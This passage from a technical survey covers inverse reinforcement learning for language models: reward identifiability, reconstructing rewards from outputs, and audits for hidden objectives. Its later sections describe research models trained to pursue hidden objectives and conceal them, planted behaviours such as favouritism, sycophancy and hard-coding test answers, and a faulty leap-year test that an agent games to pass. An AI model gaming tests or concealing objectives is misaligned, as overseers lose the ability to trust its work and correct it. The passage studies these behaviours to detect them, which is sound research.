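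R(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + V(x)

where V(x) is β log Z(x). This is also the average that the best policy achieves on prompt x, counting both reward and penalty, so V is the agent's value function at the start of a response. The formula is a simple case of the one-environment formula. The whole response is a single action with no next state, β takes the place of λ, and the penalty in effect adds β log π_ref to the reward.

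Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two responses equally often. If the trained model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, the log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, so the rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The model would behave the same way whether the rewards were 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100. Rewards are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They also note that such an amount has no effect on the human comparisons, because people compare two responses to the same prompt. The training data therefore don't determine the level of the reward, so developers set it by convention. Some shift the rewards so that they average zero. The method of Rafailov and colleagues uses β log(π/π_ref) itself as the reward,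 which amounts to setting V(x) to zero for every prompt. If a poem has a higher reward than a proof on this measure, the difference may come entirely from the convention.

Researchers now also use the formula to reconstruct rewards from a model's outputs. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others come from the reference model. All the responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and doesn't have to be calculated. The network still scores every response to every prompt, but its training never compares prompts, so any difference in score level between them comes from how the network happens to generalise.

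An observer who can't query the reference model can recover only the sum of R and β log π_ref. In the example, if the reference model had already given the first response 80% of the time, the two rewards would be equal, and the trained model's preference would come entirely from the reference model. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. The formula also assumes that training reached the best policy. If training stopped early, the log ratio still gives a reward that would explain the model's behaviour, but not necessarily the one the developers used.

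### Rewards for single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same reasoning to each token. If s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with that token added, then

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping without discounting. Summing the equation over a whole response cancels every value except V at the prompt, which gives the formula for R(x,y) again. An observer can therefore infer a response's total reward up to V(x), but not how that reward is divided among the tokens. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which recovers token-level rewards from example responses, likewise finds them unique only up to potential shaping. Many researchers avoid the question by assuming that only the end token receives a reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes this assumption.

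Token-level scores are easy to misread, as an example from Rafailov and colleagues shows. In an online post, a job applicant asks whether to negotiate an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The trained model's log ratios changed mainly at the altered words. The reward may penalise those words directly. But if the whole reward came at the end, a wrong salary would still lower the expected total reward from that point on, and the log ratio would fall at the same word.

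Reading a language model's logits, the scores it computes for every possible token before producing probabilities, doesn't reveal V either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that this free amount is the undetermined potential. A training method that depends only on the probabilities doesn't fix the level of the logits, so their level is not evidence about V.

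### New user prompts

An experimenter can vary the user's prompt, the system instructions or the tool environment, each of which enters the decision process at a different point. The papers on token-level rewards do not apply the identification theorems to this kind of variation. The arguments from here on are therefore new derivations from the theorems and the formula for R(x,y), not published results, except where a source is cited.

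A new user prompt is a new starting state. Nothing the model writes changes the prompt, so the prompt is an exogenous variable. By the theorem of Rolland and colleagues, behaviour therefore leaves at least one number undetermined for each prompt, as it did for each kind of weather in the maze. With 1,000 prompts and ten possible responses to each, there are 10,000 unknown rewards. Behaviour determines 9,000 differences between them but leaves 1,000 levels unknown, one for each prompt. Adding 1,000 more prompts would add 1,000 more unknown levels.

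The levels matter once the model can influence what it works on, for example when an agent decides whether to continue with a difficult job, hand it over or start another. Predicting how the model will respond to a given prompt doesn't require them.

A second problem is that the responses to a new prompt are new actions in a new state, so their rewards could be anything. This problem didn't arise in the simulations because all the mazes had the same squares, and what an observer learned about a square in one maze carried over to the next. To learn about the rewards for a new prompt from earlier prompts, the observer has to assume that the reward depends on features that recur across prompts.

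Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and length, β is 1, and the reference model has no preference between the responses. On one prompt, the correct response is 100 words longer than the wrong one, and the model chooses it 80% of the time. The weight on correctness plus the weight on 100 words is therefore 1.39. On another prompt, the correct response is 100 words shorter and the model chooses it 60% of the time, so the first weight minus the second is 0.41. Correctness is then worth about 0.9 points and an extra 100 words about 0.5. On a third prompt, where both responses are the same length, the model should choose the correct one about 71% of the time. A clearly different figure would show that the reward has some other form.

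Even with this assumption, a feature that all the responses to a prompt share cancels out of every comparison, so no set of prompts of this kind can show whether a model would rather work on mathematics or poetry. A maze without lava has the same limit. Larian and colleagues confirmed on 200 random layouts that the remaining ambiguity depends on the layout.

Conversations are a partial exception, because a user's next message depends on the model's last reply. A model that steered users towards some questions and away from others would reveal which ones it valued. But Rafailov and colleagues note that developers usually train a model on one reply at a time. This gives the model no reason to plan for the next message, so a lack of steering would be weak evidence about the levels.

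### Letting the model choose its task

An experimenter can compare rewards across prompts by letting the model choose which prompt it gets. Suppose a first message describes tasks A and B, and the model names one and then carries it out. If naming a task carries no reward of its own, the model is choosing between V(A) and V(B). If β is also 1 and the reference model picks each task equally often, the log odds of choosing A equal V(A) − V(B). So if the model chooses A 73% of the time, V(A) is about 1 higher than V(B).

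This puts the rewards for both tasks on one scale. The table continues the example with two possible responses to each task, which the reference model gives equally often, and sets V(B) to zero.

| Task and response | Share of responses | Reward within the task | Reward on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 80% | V(A) + 0.47 | 1.47 |
| A, second | 20% | V(A) − 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B, first | 50% | V(B) | 0 |
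| B, second | 50% | V(B) | 0 |

Even the response the model usually avoids in task A has a slightly higher reward than either response in task B. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains unknown. For 1,000 tasks, 999 such comparisons are enough to link all the reward levels, provided they form an unbroken chain.

Further comparisons test the assumptions. If the model chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it instead chooses A and C equally often, no set of values fits all three comparisons. The model may then have no stable value for each task, or it may choose between tasks without anticipating how well it will do on them. The second possibility is worth considering because a model trained on single responses has had no practice in choosing tasks.

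Naming a task might also carry a reward of its own. For example, the model could favour whichever task comes first in the message. The experimenter can correct for this by presenting the tasks in both orders. If the model chooses A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the log odds are 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the difference in value between the tasks, and half the difference between them, also 1, is the reward for coming first.

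Swapping the order doesn't remove a reward that belongs to the name of the task. Training may have rewarded a model for declaring an interest in charity work, for example, whether or not it values doing any. An experimenter can separate the two by changing how much the choice matters. Suppose that the model learns that its choice will take effect with probability q, and that otherwise a coin toss will decide. The log odds of choosing A are then

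c + q(V(A) − V(B))

where c is the extra reward for naming A. If the model chooses A 73% of the time when its choice always counts and 60% when it never does, c is about 0.4 and the difference in value is about 0.6. The model has the same states and actions in both cases but different transition dynamics, so this is a small version of the two-environment theorem. It works only if the model believes what it has learned about q.

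The economists' reference option, which Kang describes, would also fix the levels. A model can refuse any request, but refusal is probably a poor reference option because refusing a recipe is unlikely to have the same reward as refusing instructions for a weapon. If the two rewards differ, treating them as equal shifts the levels of the two prompts by different amounts, and no one could detect the mistake from the responses.

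### Discount factors and deadlines

Two discount factors can determine a reward up to a constant in a maze, but even a small token tree can fail Rolland and colleagues' condition for varying only the discount factor. The smallest tree with more than one step is one where the model writes two tokens and has two choices for each. Its seven states are the prompt, two unfinished responses and four finished ones. For this tree, the condition requires the difference between the two actions' transition matrices to have rank 6. Neither action changes anything in the four finished states, so those rows of the difference are zero. The other three rows are independent, so the rank is only 3.

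With one discount factor, seven numbers remain undetermined. Adding the second reduces this to four, including the usual constant. Some of this ambiguity concerns rewards the model might receive after the response has ended. If the observer assumes there are no such rewards, two undetermined numbers remain, a bonus for the first token and a bonus for the second, whichever tokens they are. The model receives both bonuses whatever it writes, because it always writes two tokens.

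Real models can end a response early, which helps identify their rewards. A model that stops after one token gives up any bonus for the second, so how likely it is to stop is evidence about that bonus. If the model can stop at any point and earns nothing afterwards, its behaviour under two discount factors determines every token's reward up to one number for the prompt. Varying the discount factor could therefore show how a response's reward is divided among its tokens, but not how rewards compare across prompts.

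The experimenter would also need a discount factor that they could vary. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers typically don't discount in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *ShiQ* (2025) allows the discount factor to depend on the state and action, but sets it to 1 when the reward is for the whole response. Sun and van der Schaar interpret the discount factor as a preference for brevity. Without discounting, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the short answer would keep 97% of its reward and the long one almost none.

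Telling a model that it might be interrupted could also change its discount factor, as random endings do for an agent in a maze. Cutting responses off without warning doesn't work, because the model doesn't know about the cut and behaves as before. An observer who assumes its discount factor has changed will then infer the wrong reward.

Another option is to tell the agent how many steps remain, since an agent with a deadline can reveal its reward in a single environment. This adds nothing on the token tree, because Cao and colleagues' result requires an agent that can return to its starting state, and a language model never returns to text it has passed.

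Deadlines are more useful for an agent with tools, if its reward depends on the state of its files and not on the conversation history. Suppose a quick repair is worth 3 points immediately, while a thorough one is worth 1 point for each later step. With β at 1 and a neutral reference model, an agent with two later steps chooses the quick repair 73% of the time, and an agent with four chooses it 27% of the time. An observer who knows when each repair is rewarded can work out both point values from these two figures. The calculation assumes that a sentence about the deadline affects only the agent's plans. The sentence might also act as a request to be quick, which would change the reward.

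### System instructions

Developers place system instructions before the conversation to control how a model behaves. An instruction to answer in French makes French responses more likely, and the obvious explanation is that the model now pursues a different reward.

To help identify the reward, the shared-reward assumption must limit how the reward can depend on the instruction. Without such a limit, an observer can always keep the assumption true by counting the instruction as part of the prompt. R(x,y) is then a single function, but it can take different values under different instructions, so it would fit any behaviour. The strictest limit is that the reward doesn't depend on the instruction. A looser one is that the instruction adds a term to a reward that otherwise stays the same, like the task-specific rewards that Amin, Jiang and Singh added to a person's unknown concerns.

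Behaviour can contradict the looser version. Suppose a model chooses between a short and a long response, with β at 1 and a reference model that is indifferent between them with or without an instruction to be brief. On one prompt, the instruction raises the share of short responses from 50% to 88%, so it adds 2 points to the reward for the short response. On another prompt, the model chooses the short response 27% of the time without the instruction. Adding the same 2 points should raise that share to 73%. If the share rises to 95% instead, the instruction did more than add a fixed bonus for brevity.

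A system instruction can't be used to measure the unknown reward the way Amin, Jiang and Singh use task-specific rewards, because nobody knows in advance how much the instruction changes a model's reward.

Some instructions describe the situation instead of asking for anything. "Your session will end after three commands" describes the deadline, and "these files are a disposable copy" describes the consequences of deleting them. If the model believes such statements and they leave its reward unchanged, they act as changes to the environment, which is what the theorems require. But the model might also read the second statement as permission to delete the files. Either reading would lead it to delete more of them, so the comparison wouldn't show which was responsible. An experimenter can reduce this problem by leaving out the statement and letting the agent find the backup copy.

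### Tool environments

Tools are the closest counterpart to the walls of a maze. When an agent runs a command, the environment adds the result to the conversation. The possible conversations still form a tree, but the model no longer determines every branch. An experimenter can keep the same commands and change what they do, for example by making a file read-only, connecting a program to a different database or making a service fail half of the time.

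If a command can lead to either of two results, the experimenter can vary their probabilities to learn how much more the agent values one than the other, as with q in the choice between tasks. This method works for anything the agent's commands can influence. The level of the original prompt remains unknown, because no command can change which task the agent received.

To use the rank condition, the observer needs environments with the same states. Whole conversations are too numerous and specific to serve as states, so the observer has to describe the situation more coarsely, for example by whether the code works, whether the tests pass and whether a backup exists. With a few dozen such states, a computer can check the rank immediately. The observer then assumes that the reward depends only on what the description includes. If the agent also values a tidy log of its actions, and the description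 leaves the log out, the observer will attribute the resulting behaviour to some other preference.

The theorems assume that the agent plans with the true transition probabilities, so the agent must also know how its tools behave. A language model learns about its tools from documentation and earlier results, and it may be wrong. If an experimenter secretly changes a command, the model will keep using it as before until something unexpected happens. An observer who assumes that the model knew about the change is using the wrong transition probabilities, which Skalse and Abate found to be among the more damaging mistakes. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the agent a few practice runs or by updating the documentation.

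### A faulty test

A coding agent might receive a task description and a set of tests that it can run. Its behaviour might fit a reward for doing the task or a reward for passing the visible tests. The second is realistic, since Beigi and colleagues list making tests pass without completing the task among the known ways trained models exploit flawed rewards.

As long as the tests are sound, code passes them exactly when it does the task. Every run is then equally likely under a reward for passing the tests and a reward for doing the task, so even a thousand successful runs don't change the odds between the two.

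Now suppose the experimenter asks for a function that recognises leap years but makes one test wrong. The task description gives the correct rule, under which 1900 was not a leap year, but the test requires the function to classify it as one. The agent can follow the description and fail the test, or add an exception for 1900 and pass. In a single run, it adds the exception. If an agent rewarded for passing would do this with probability 0.9 and an agent rewarded for doing the task with probability 0.1, the run multiplies the odds in favour of the reward for passing by 9. An observer who began with even odds now has odds of 9:1 for that reward, a probability of 90%.

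The two probabilities depend on how strong the observer assumes the rewards are. With β at 1 and a neutral reference model, they correspond to a reward difference of ln 9, about 2.2 points, between the two courses of action. If the difference were half as large, the probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the same run would give odds of only 3:1.

They also depend on how the agent understands the test. An agent that wants to do the task might take the test as a correction to the description. Suppose it does so half the time, and then adds the exception with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of adding the exception is now 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the odds after the run are only 1.8:1. After a second run with the same result, an observer who ignored this possibility would calculate odds of 81:1, when the correct odds are about 3:1. Repeating the experiment therefore makes the observer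 more confident without correcting the mistake. A better second experiment would use a fault that nobody could take for a correction, such as a test that requires the same year to be both a leap year and not one, and would give the agent an easy way to skip that test.

The agent may also have separate rewards for doing the task and for passing the tests. Runs with sound tests then reveal only the sum of the two rewards. A faulty test sets one reward against the other, so how often the agent adds the exception reveals the difference between them. The observer can work out both rewards from their sum and difference.

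A faulty test doesn't separate every pair of rewards. An agent that values passing the tests and one that values a report of success, even a false one, would both add the exception. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs another environment, such as one where the agent can edit the report without changing the code.

### What ordinary use supplies

Developers already observe their models in many different contexts. The deployment distribution, the mix of contexts in ordinary use, includes millions of prompts, many system instructions and many tools, some of which are broken. If one coding session in 10,000 has a faulty test, a million sessions include about 100 natural versions of the leap-year experiment.

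The other 999,900 sessions don't help distinguish the two rewards. An experimenter who can make a test faulty could collect as many informative runs in an afternoon. *Learning from Failures* makes the related argument that methods that weight all comparisons between responses equally inherit the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. It treats a model's failures as additional constraints on the reward.

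Finding the 100 useful sessions is also difficult, because someone has to know what the correct result would have been. In ordinary use, several things usually change at once. For example, companies that ask for brief answers may also have customers who ask simpler questions, so their sessions don't show what the instruction did. An experimenter can avoid this by sending the same question with and without the instruction.

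Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many sessions a developer collects. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with one fixed mix of starting states and one set of transition dynamics, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that never occur. For a chatbot that answers one request at a time, shaping includes changes to the overall reward level of any prompt, since users choose the tasks. The arbitrary changes can affect any opportunity the model has never had, such as access to its own training data, and in practice also situations so rare that no one has recorded them.

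A developer can still predict how the model will behave in the same mix of contexts, because all the remaining rewards imply the same behaviour there. The ambiguity matters when the contexts change, for example when a chatbot becomes an agent that chooses its own tasks. Before that happens, an observer can see the relevant choices only by staging them. Staging adds a context that ordinary use lacks, and the observer then has to assume that the model's reward is the same in the staged context as in the real one.

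## Experiments that reconstruct a language model's reward from its outputs

Several groups have run inverse reinforcement learning on real language models, mostly with the same design. They train a model with a reward function they have chosen, usually one that penalises toxic text. They then fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher than those it gave before training, and check this fitted reward against the one they chose.

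*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to reconstruct a language model's reward from its outputs, using two very small models. Much the same group later wrote *The Alignment Auditor* and *Learning from Failures*. Beigi and colleagues used a similar design on a larger model.

| Study | Models (parameters) | Text used for fitting | Form of the fitted reward |
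|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia (70 and 410 million) | 1,500 online comments, half of them toxic | Weighted sum of the model's internal features |
| *The Alignment Auditor* | Pythia, SmolLM and Llama (70 million to 8 billion) | Responses to toxic prompts and, separately, to requests for help | Probability distribution over such weighted sums |
| *Learning from Failures* | Pythia, SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 (135 to 410 million) | 20,000 pairs of responses to toxic prompts for each model | Small network that reads a summary of the text |
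| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2 (7 billion) | Responses to the same prompts before and after training | Separate network that reads prompt and response |

The first three studies score a response without using the prompt, so they fix the unknown constant for each prompt by assumption. *rePIRL* (2026) also applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, but to get a useful training reward from an expert's worked reasoning rather than to find out what a model already pursues.

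### Agreement with the true reward

Joselowitz and colleagues tested how well the fitted rewards sorted 500 unseen comments into toxic and non-toxic. The reward for the smaller model got 84.2% right, and the reward for the larger one got 88.5%. Both did slightly better than the true reward. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the method recovered the true reward, since a perfect copy would have scored lower.

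The fitted rewards also depended little on how the trained models behaved. The 1,500 comments already had toxicity labels and were used in place of outputs from an untrained model and a perfectly trained one, so the fitting was close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier. Training had hardly changed the larger model, whose toxicity probability on a standard set of prompts fell from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet its fitted reward was the more accurate of the two. With noisy demonstrations from a poorly trained model, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

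Beigi and colleagues compared fitted rewards directly with the true ones. They trained Llama-2 separately on each of five reward models and fitted a reward to the responses from each run. The fitted and true rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 84–88% of the time, and their rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results table shows it as the maximum.) Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and further pairs added little. Increasing the size of the network also helped only up to a point. They suggest that beyond this point, accuracy is limited by how much information the responses contain.

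*Learning from Failures* gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It tries this with two standard methods. Max-margin requires the trained model's response to score higher by a set amount, and max-entropy treats the preference as probabilistic.

The table shows the results for the Pythia model. F1 measures how well the reward sorts toxic from non-toxic text. The STARC distance compares the fitted scores with the true ones after removing differences in scale and level. A perfect match gives 0, and unrelated scores would give about 1.4 if both were normally distributed.

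| Method | F1 (higher is better) | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, all pairs equal | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy, all pairs equal | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Max-entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

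In the paper's table, the label-free version raises the STARC distance for the max-margin method by 24%, from 0.686 to 0.850. The text instead reports that this version has the lowest distance, with a reduction of up to 24%. The distance falls only when true labels pick out the failures, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have those labels. The text also reports less variation between runs, but the spread in STARC distance is larger for all four versions that emphasise failures.

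A reward's F1 can improve while its STARC distance gets worse. F1 depends only on whether each response scores on the correct side of a threshold, whereas STARC distance depends on how far apart all the scores are. Forcing near-ties apart may therefore help with classification but distort the scores.

### How much ambiguity remains

Joselowitz and colleagues kept a copy of the fitted reward after each of 60 passes of training. They show eight copies that sorted comments about equally well, with F1 above 0.80, but gave quite different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. They treat these as different human preferences that a developer could choose between. But at least some of this variety is not a difference in preferences, because a reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text differs from one of 0 and −10 only by a constant.

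*The Alignment Auditor* measures the ambiguity with the log-determinant of the covariance of its distribution over the reward's weights. Here that is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a narrower distribution. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was −196 with one round of fitting and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs of responses barely changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

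If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's hidden state, the drop of 701 means that a typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. The 8-billion-parameter model reached −1,285, which the paper takes as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify. But that model has twice as many weights, and if both fits started from the same prior, its distribution is wider per weight.

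The five rounds also divide one pool of data equally, so they don't vary the kind of context. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. Any genuine narrowing must come from more data of the same kind, which can't separate two rewards that agree on all of it.

Worse, the log-determinant can fall when the ambiguity hasn't, because the method treats the weights as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose each trained response differs from its partner by equal amounts in swearing and in hostility. The pairs then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, the correct standard deviation is still about 0.71 when the method reports 0.1 for each, and the difference between the weights is as uncertain as it was at the start. A low log-determinant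 is therefore poor evidence that the rival rewards have been ruled out.

#### A theorem about failures

*Learning from Failures* proves that giving weight to failures shrinks the set of consistent rewards. In the max-margin case, the proof relies on requiring a larger reward gap between the two responses in a pair when that pair is a failure. Suppose a reward gives gaps of 1 and 2 on two pairs, and the new rule requires a gap of 3 on the first. The rule excludes that reward but allows the same reward multiplied by three, which has gaps of 3 and 6 and ranks every response in the same order.

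In general, any ranking that can satisfy the old constraints can also satisfy the new ones if the scores are large enough, so the theorem rules out some reward scales but no preferences. Capping the size of the scores would allow the larger gaps to rule out some preferences, but the cap could also exclude the true reward if the model values the two responses almost equally.

The max-entropy proof has a similar weakness. It shows that fewer rewards stay under a fixed limit when the penalty for failures is raised. Neither version adds an observation of the model, but the theorems on multiple environments reduce ambiguity only by adding observations.

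### Retraining and tests on other text

All four studies also retrained a model on the fitted reward to see whether it would behave like one trained on the true reward. For the smaller model of Joselowitz and colleagues, training on the true reward cut the toxicity probability from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the fitted reward cut it to 6.2%. In *Learning from Failures*, toxicity fell to about 4% with the true reward, 6% with the failure-weighted one and 9% with a standard one. When Beigi and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses from the retrained and original trained models, it chose the retrained model's 46–49% of the time, where 50% would indicate no overall preference.

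Retraining on the same kind of prompts can't distinguish between the rewards consistent with a model's behaviour, so a wrong reward can pass this test, and these results don't prove that the true one was recovered. The rewards fitted by Beigi and colleagues disagreed with the true ones on 12–16% of pairs and still produced almost the same model. They accept this, and say their method needs only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training.

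Retraining can still expose a bad reward, because a model under training may produce responses unlike any in the data used to fit the reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, the model retrained with the first-round reward learned to give fragments such as "Edit. And", which aren't toxic but don't answer the prompt. Models retrained with rewards from later rounds avoided this, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

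#### Could the prompts separate rival rewards?

A reward for avoiding hostile meaning and a reward for avoiding rude words both favour the trained model's response on most toxic prompts. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need cases such as an insult in polite language or a swear word quoted for a good reason. Joselowitz and colleagues edited some test sentences and found that the fitted score fell when they added toxic words and rose when they removed them, but either reward would produce this result.

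*Learning from Failures* comes closest to varying the evidence usefully. It kept the number of pairs fixed and changed the share in which the original model's response was toxic and the trained model's wasn't. The STARC distance fell as this share grew. When such pairs were scarce, every method did poorly, and weighting failures gave no advantage or did slightly worse. As in the mazes, an observation helps only if the rival rewards predict different behaviour in that case.

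The same paper fits its rewards to models' responses and tests them on 10,000 comments from the Jigsaw collection, where the failure-weighted reward classified 82% correctly and the standard one 77%. It also fits rewards to one type of toxicity and tests them on the others. Threats had the least in common with the other types. These tests go beyond the fitted prompts, but they all concern toxicity, and the paper acknowledges that its rewards may miss the models' broader preferences.

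*The Alignment Auditor* tests whether the method can recognise unfamiliar text. It adds irrelevant keywords to some prompts and uses the uncertainty of the reward to identify the affected responses. This gives an AUC of 0.86–0.88, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.55–0.58 for an ordinary toxicity score. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a response's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the formula, since the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features become more extreme. The uncertainty is a useful warning of unfamiliar text, but it would rise on such text whatever the model's reward was.

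### Fitting a few named goals

An observer can avoid much of this ambiguity by assuming that the reward consists of a few known parts. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, using a model that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model chooses what the speaker will say from four descriptions and their negations.

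The probability of each phrase u, given the true rating s, is proportional to

exp(α[ω_inf U_inf(u,s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u,φ)])

U_inf is high if a listener could work out the true rating from the phrase. U_soc is high if the phrase suggests a good rating, which pleases the listener. U_pre is high if the phrase makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance φ of honesty and kindness, where 1 is all honesty and 0 is all kindness. The three ω values weight these goals. α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase, so 1/α corresponds to λ in the entropy-regularised agent.

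The formula has five parameters, and eight phrases at each of five ratings give 35 independent probabilities, so the formula could easily fail to fit. The questions also include cases where honesty and kindness conflict, such as a one-star cake, for which "not amazing" is a compromise. The answer for a five-star cake reveals little about which goal the speaker cares about, because the honest answer is also the kind one.

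Murthy and colleagues fitted the formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A little reasoning before answering raised φ by about 0.23, towards honesty. Telling the models to make the listener feel good lowered φ sharply, and the models reacted more strongly to such instructions than people did in the original study. The researchers estimated the parameters separately for each instruction, so the fit doesn't show whether one underlying reward could explain all the answers.

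The average squared error on held-out answers was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. This is a weak test because the held-out answers came from the same combinations of models and instructions as the fitted ones, and random parameters are a much easier baseline to beat than, for example, a formula with one goal missing.

A second experiment is a better check because the researchers knew how the training data differed. They trained two open models on either UltraFeedback, a dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, or HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness more. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

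The restricted formula gives clear results only for the goals it includes. If a model chose phrases for some other reason, the fit would still attribute its choices to honesty, kindness or appearances. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. They also tried to extend the method from multiple choice to phrases the models wrote themselves, but ran into technical problems.

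### Objectives hidden from the investigators

In the reconstruction studies, the researchers knew what the model had learned to value and chose prompts to match. Even to find flaws in a reward, such as a bonus for padding, Beigi and colleagues' method needs about 100–500 labelled examples of the flaw. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has to find the relevant prompts first.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour chocolate in recipes even when it is out of place. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams of investigators discovered the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the successful teams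 relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This result is discouraging for attempts to infer an objective from behaviour alone, but it comes from one model and one team.

Later that year, Bricken and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a wider range of models in *AuditBench*, building 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for an AI agent to investigate. The agent can write system instructions and hold conversations with the model. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. This is easier than inferring a reward function, since the agent only has to describe the behaviour in words.

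With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three tools in which a helper model writes a varied batch of prompts raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same tools without the helper made no difference. The helper increased both the number and variety of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

The improvement also depended on how the models had acquired their behaviours. It was largest for models trained on documents that describe the behaviour, where the best tool reached a success rate of 83–87%. That tool has the model continue raw text, which may simply lead it to reproduce its training documents. For models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Varied prompts may therefore have helped more by eliciting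 memorised descriptions than by revealing the models' preferences through their choices.

Some planted behaviours appear only in particular contexts. One model gives researchers at Anthropic nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, which distinguishes favouritism from general optimism.

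No fixed set of prompts was best for identifying every planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an auditing program that they ran on 106 standard scenarios. With these, the agent identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. The agent often missed another planted behaviour, hard-coding the answers to tests when a programming problem was impossible, because it asked general questions about coding. Similarly, an observer who watched only runs with sound tests would miss a preference for passing tests.

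Researchers who can look inside the model or train it further have other options, but the choice of text still matters. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. On the model with 52 false beliefs, the comparison turned up words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the beliefs. One belief concerns colour words in Spanish responses, and words for colours turned up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

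*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) recovers three planted objectives from two models' internal features, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Some of the features referred to the dessert by name, and suppressing features like these removed the planted behaviours completely. But the researchers chose prompts they knew would bring out each objective, and the models behaved normally on other prompts.

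*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) takes the opposite approach. An auditor can identify a hidden behaviour without knowing which context triggers it, by observing how the model learns from examples of that behaviour. The auditor must therefore already suspect the behaviour and have examples similar to it. It is unknown how similar the examples need to be, or how often the method raises false alarms or misses hidden behaviours.

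## Experiments that vary the instructions and situations given to an agent

An observer can often choose between two explanations for an agent's behaviour by changing only the feature of the situation on which the explanations differ, as with the faulty test for a coding agent. An early example comes from small game-playing agents.

### A coin that was always in the same place

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that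 an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was rewarded for in training.

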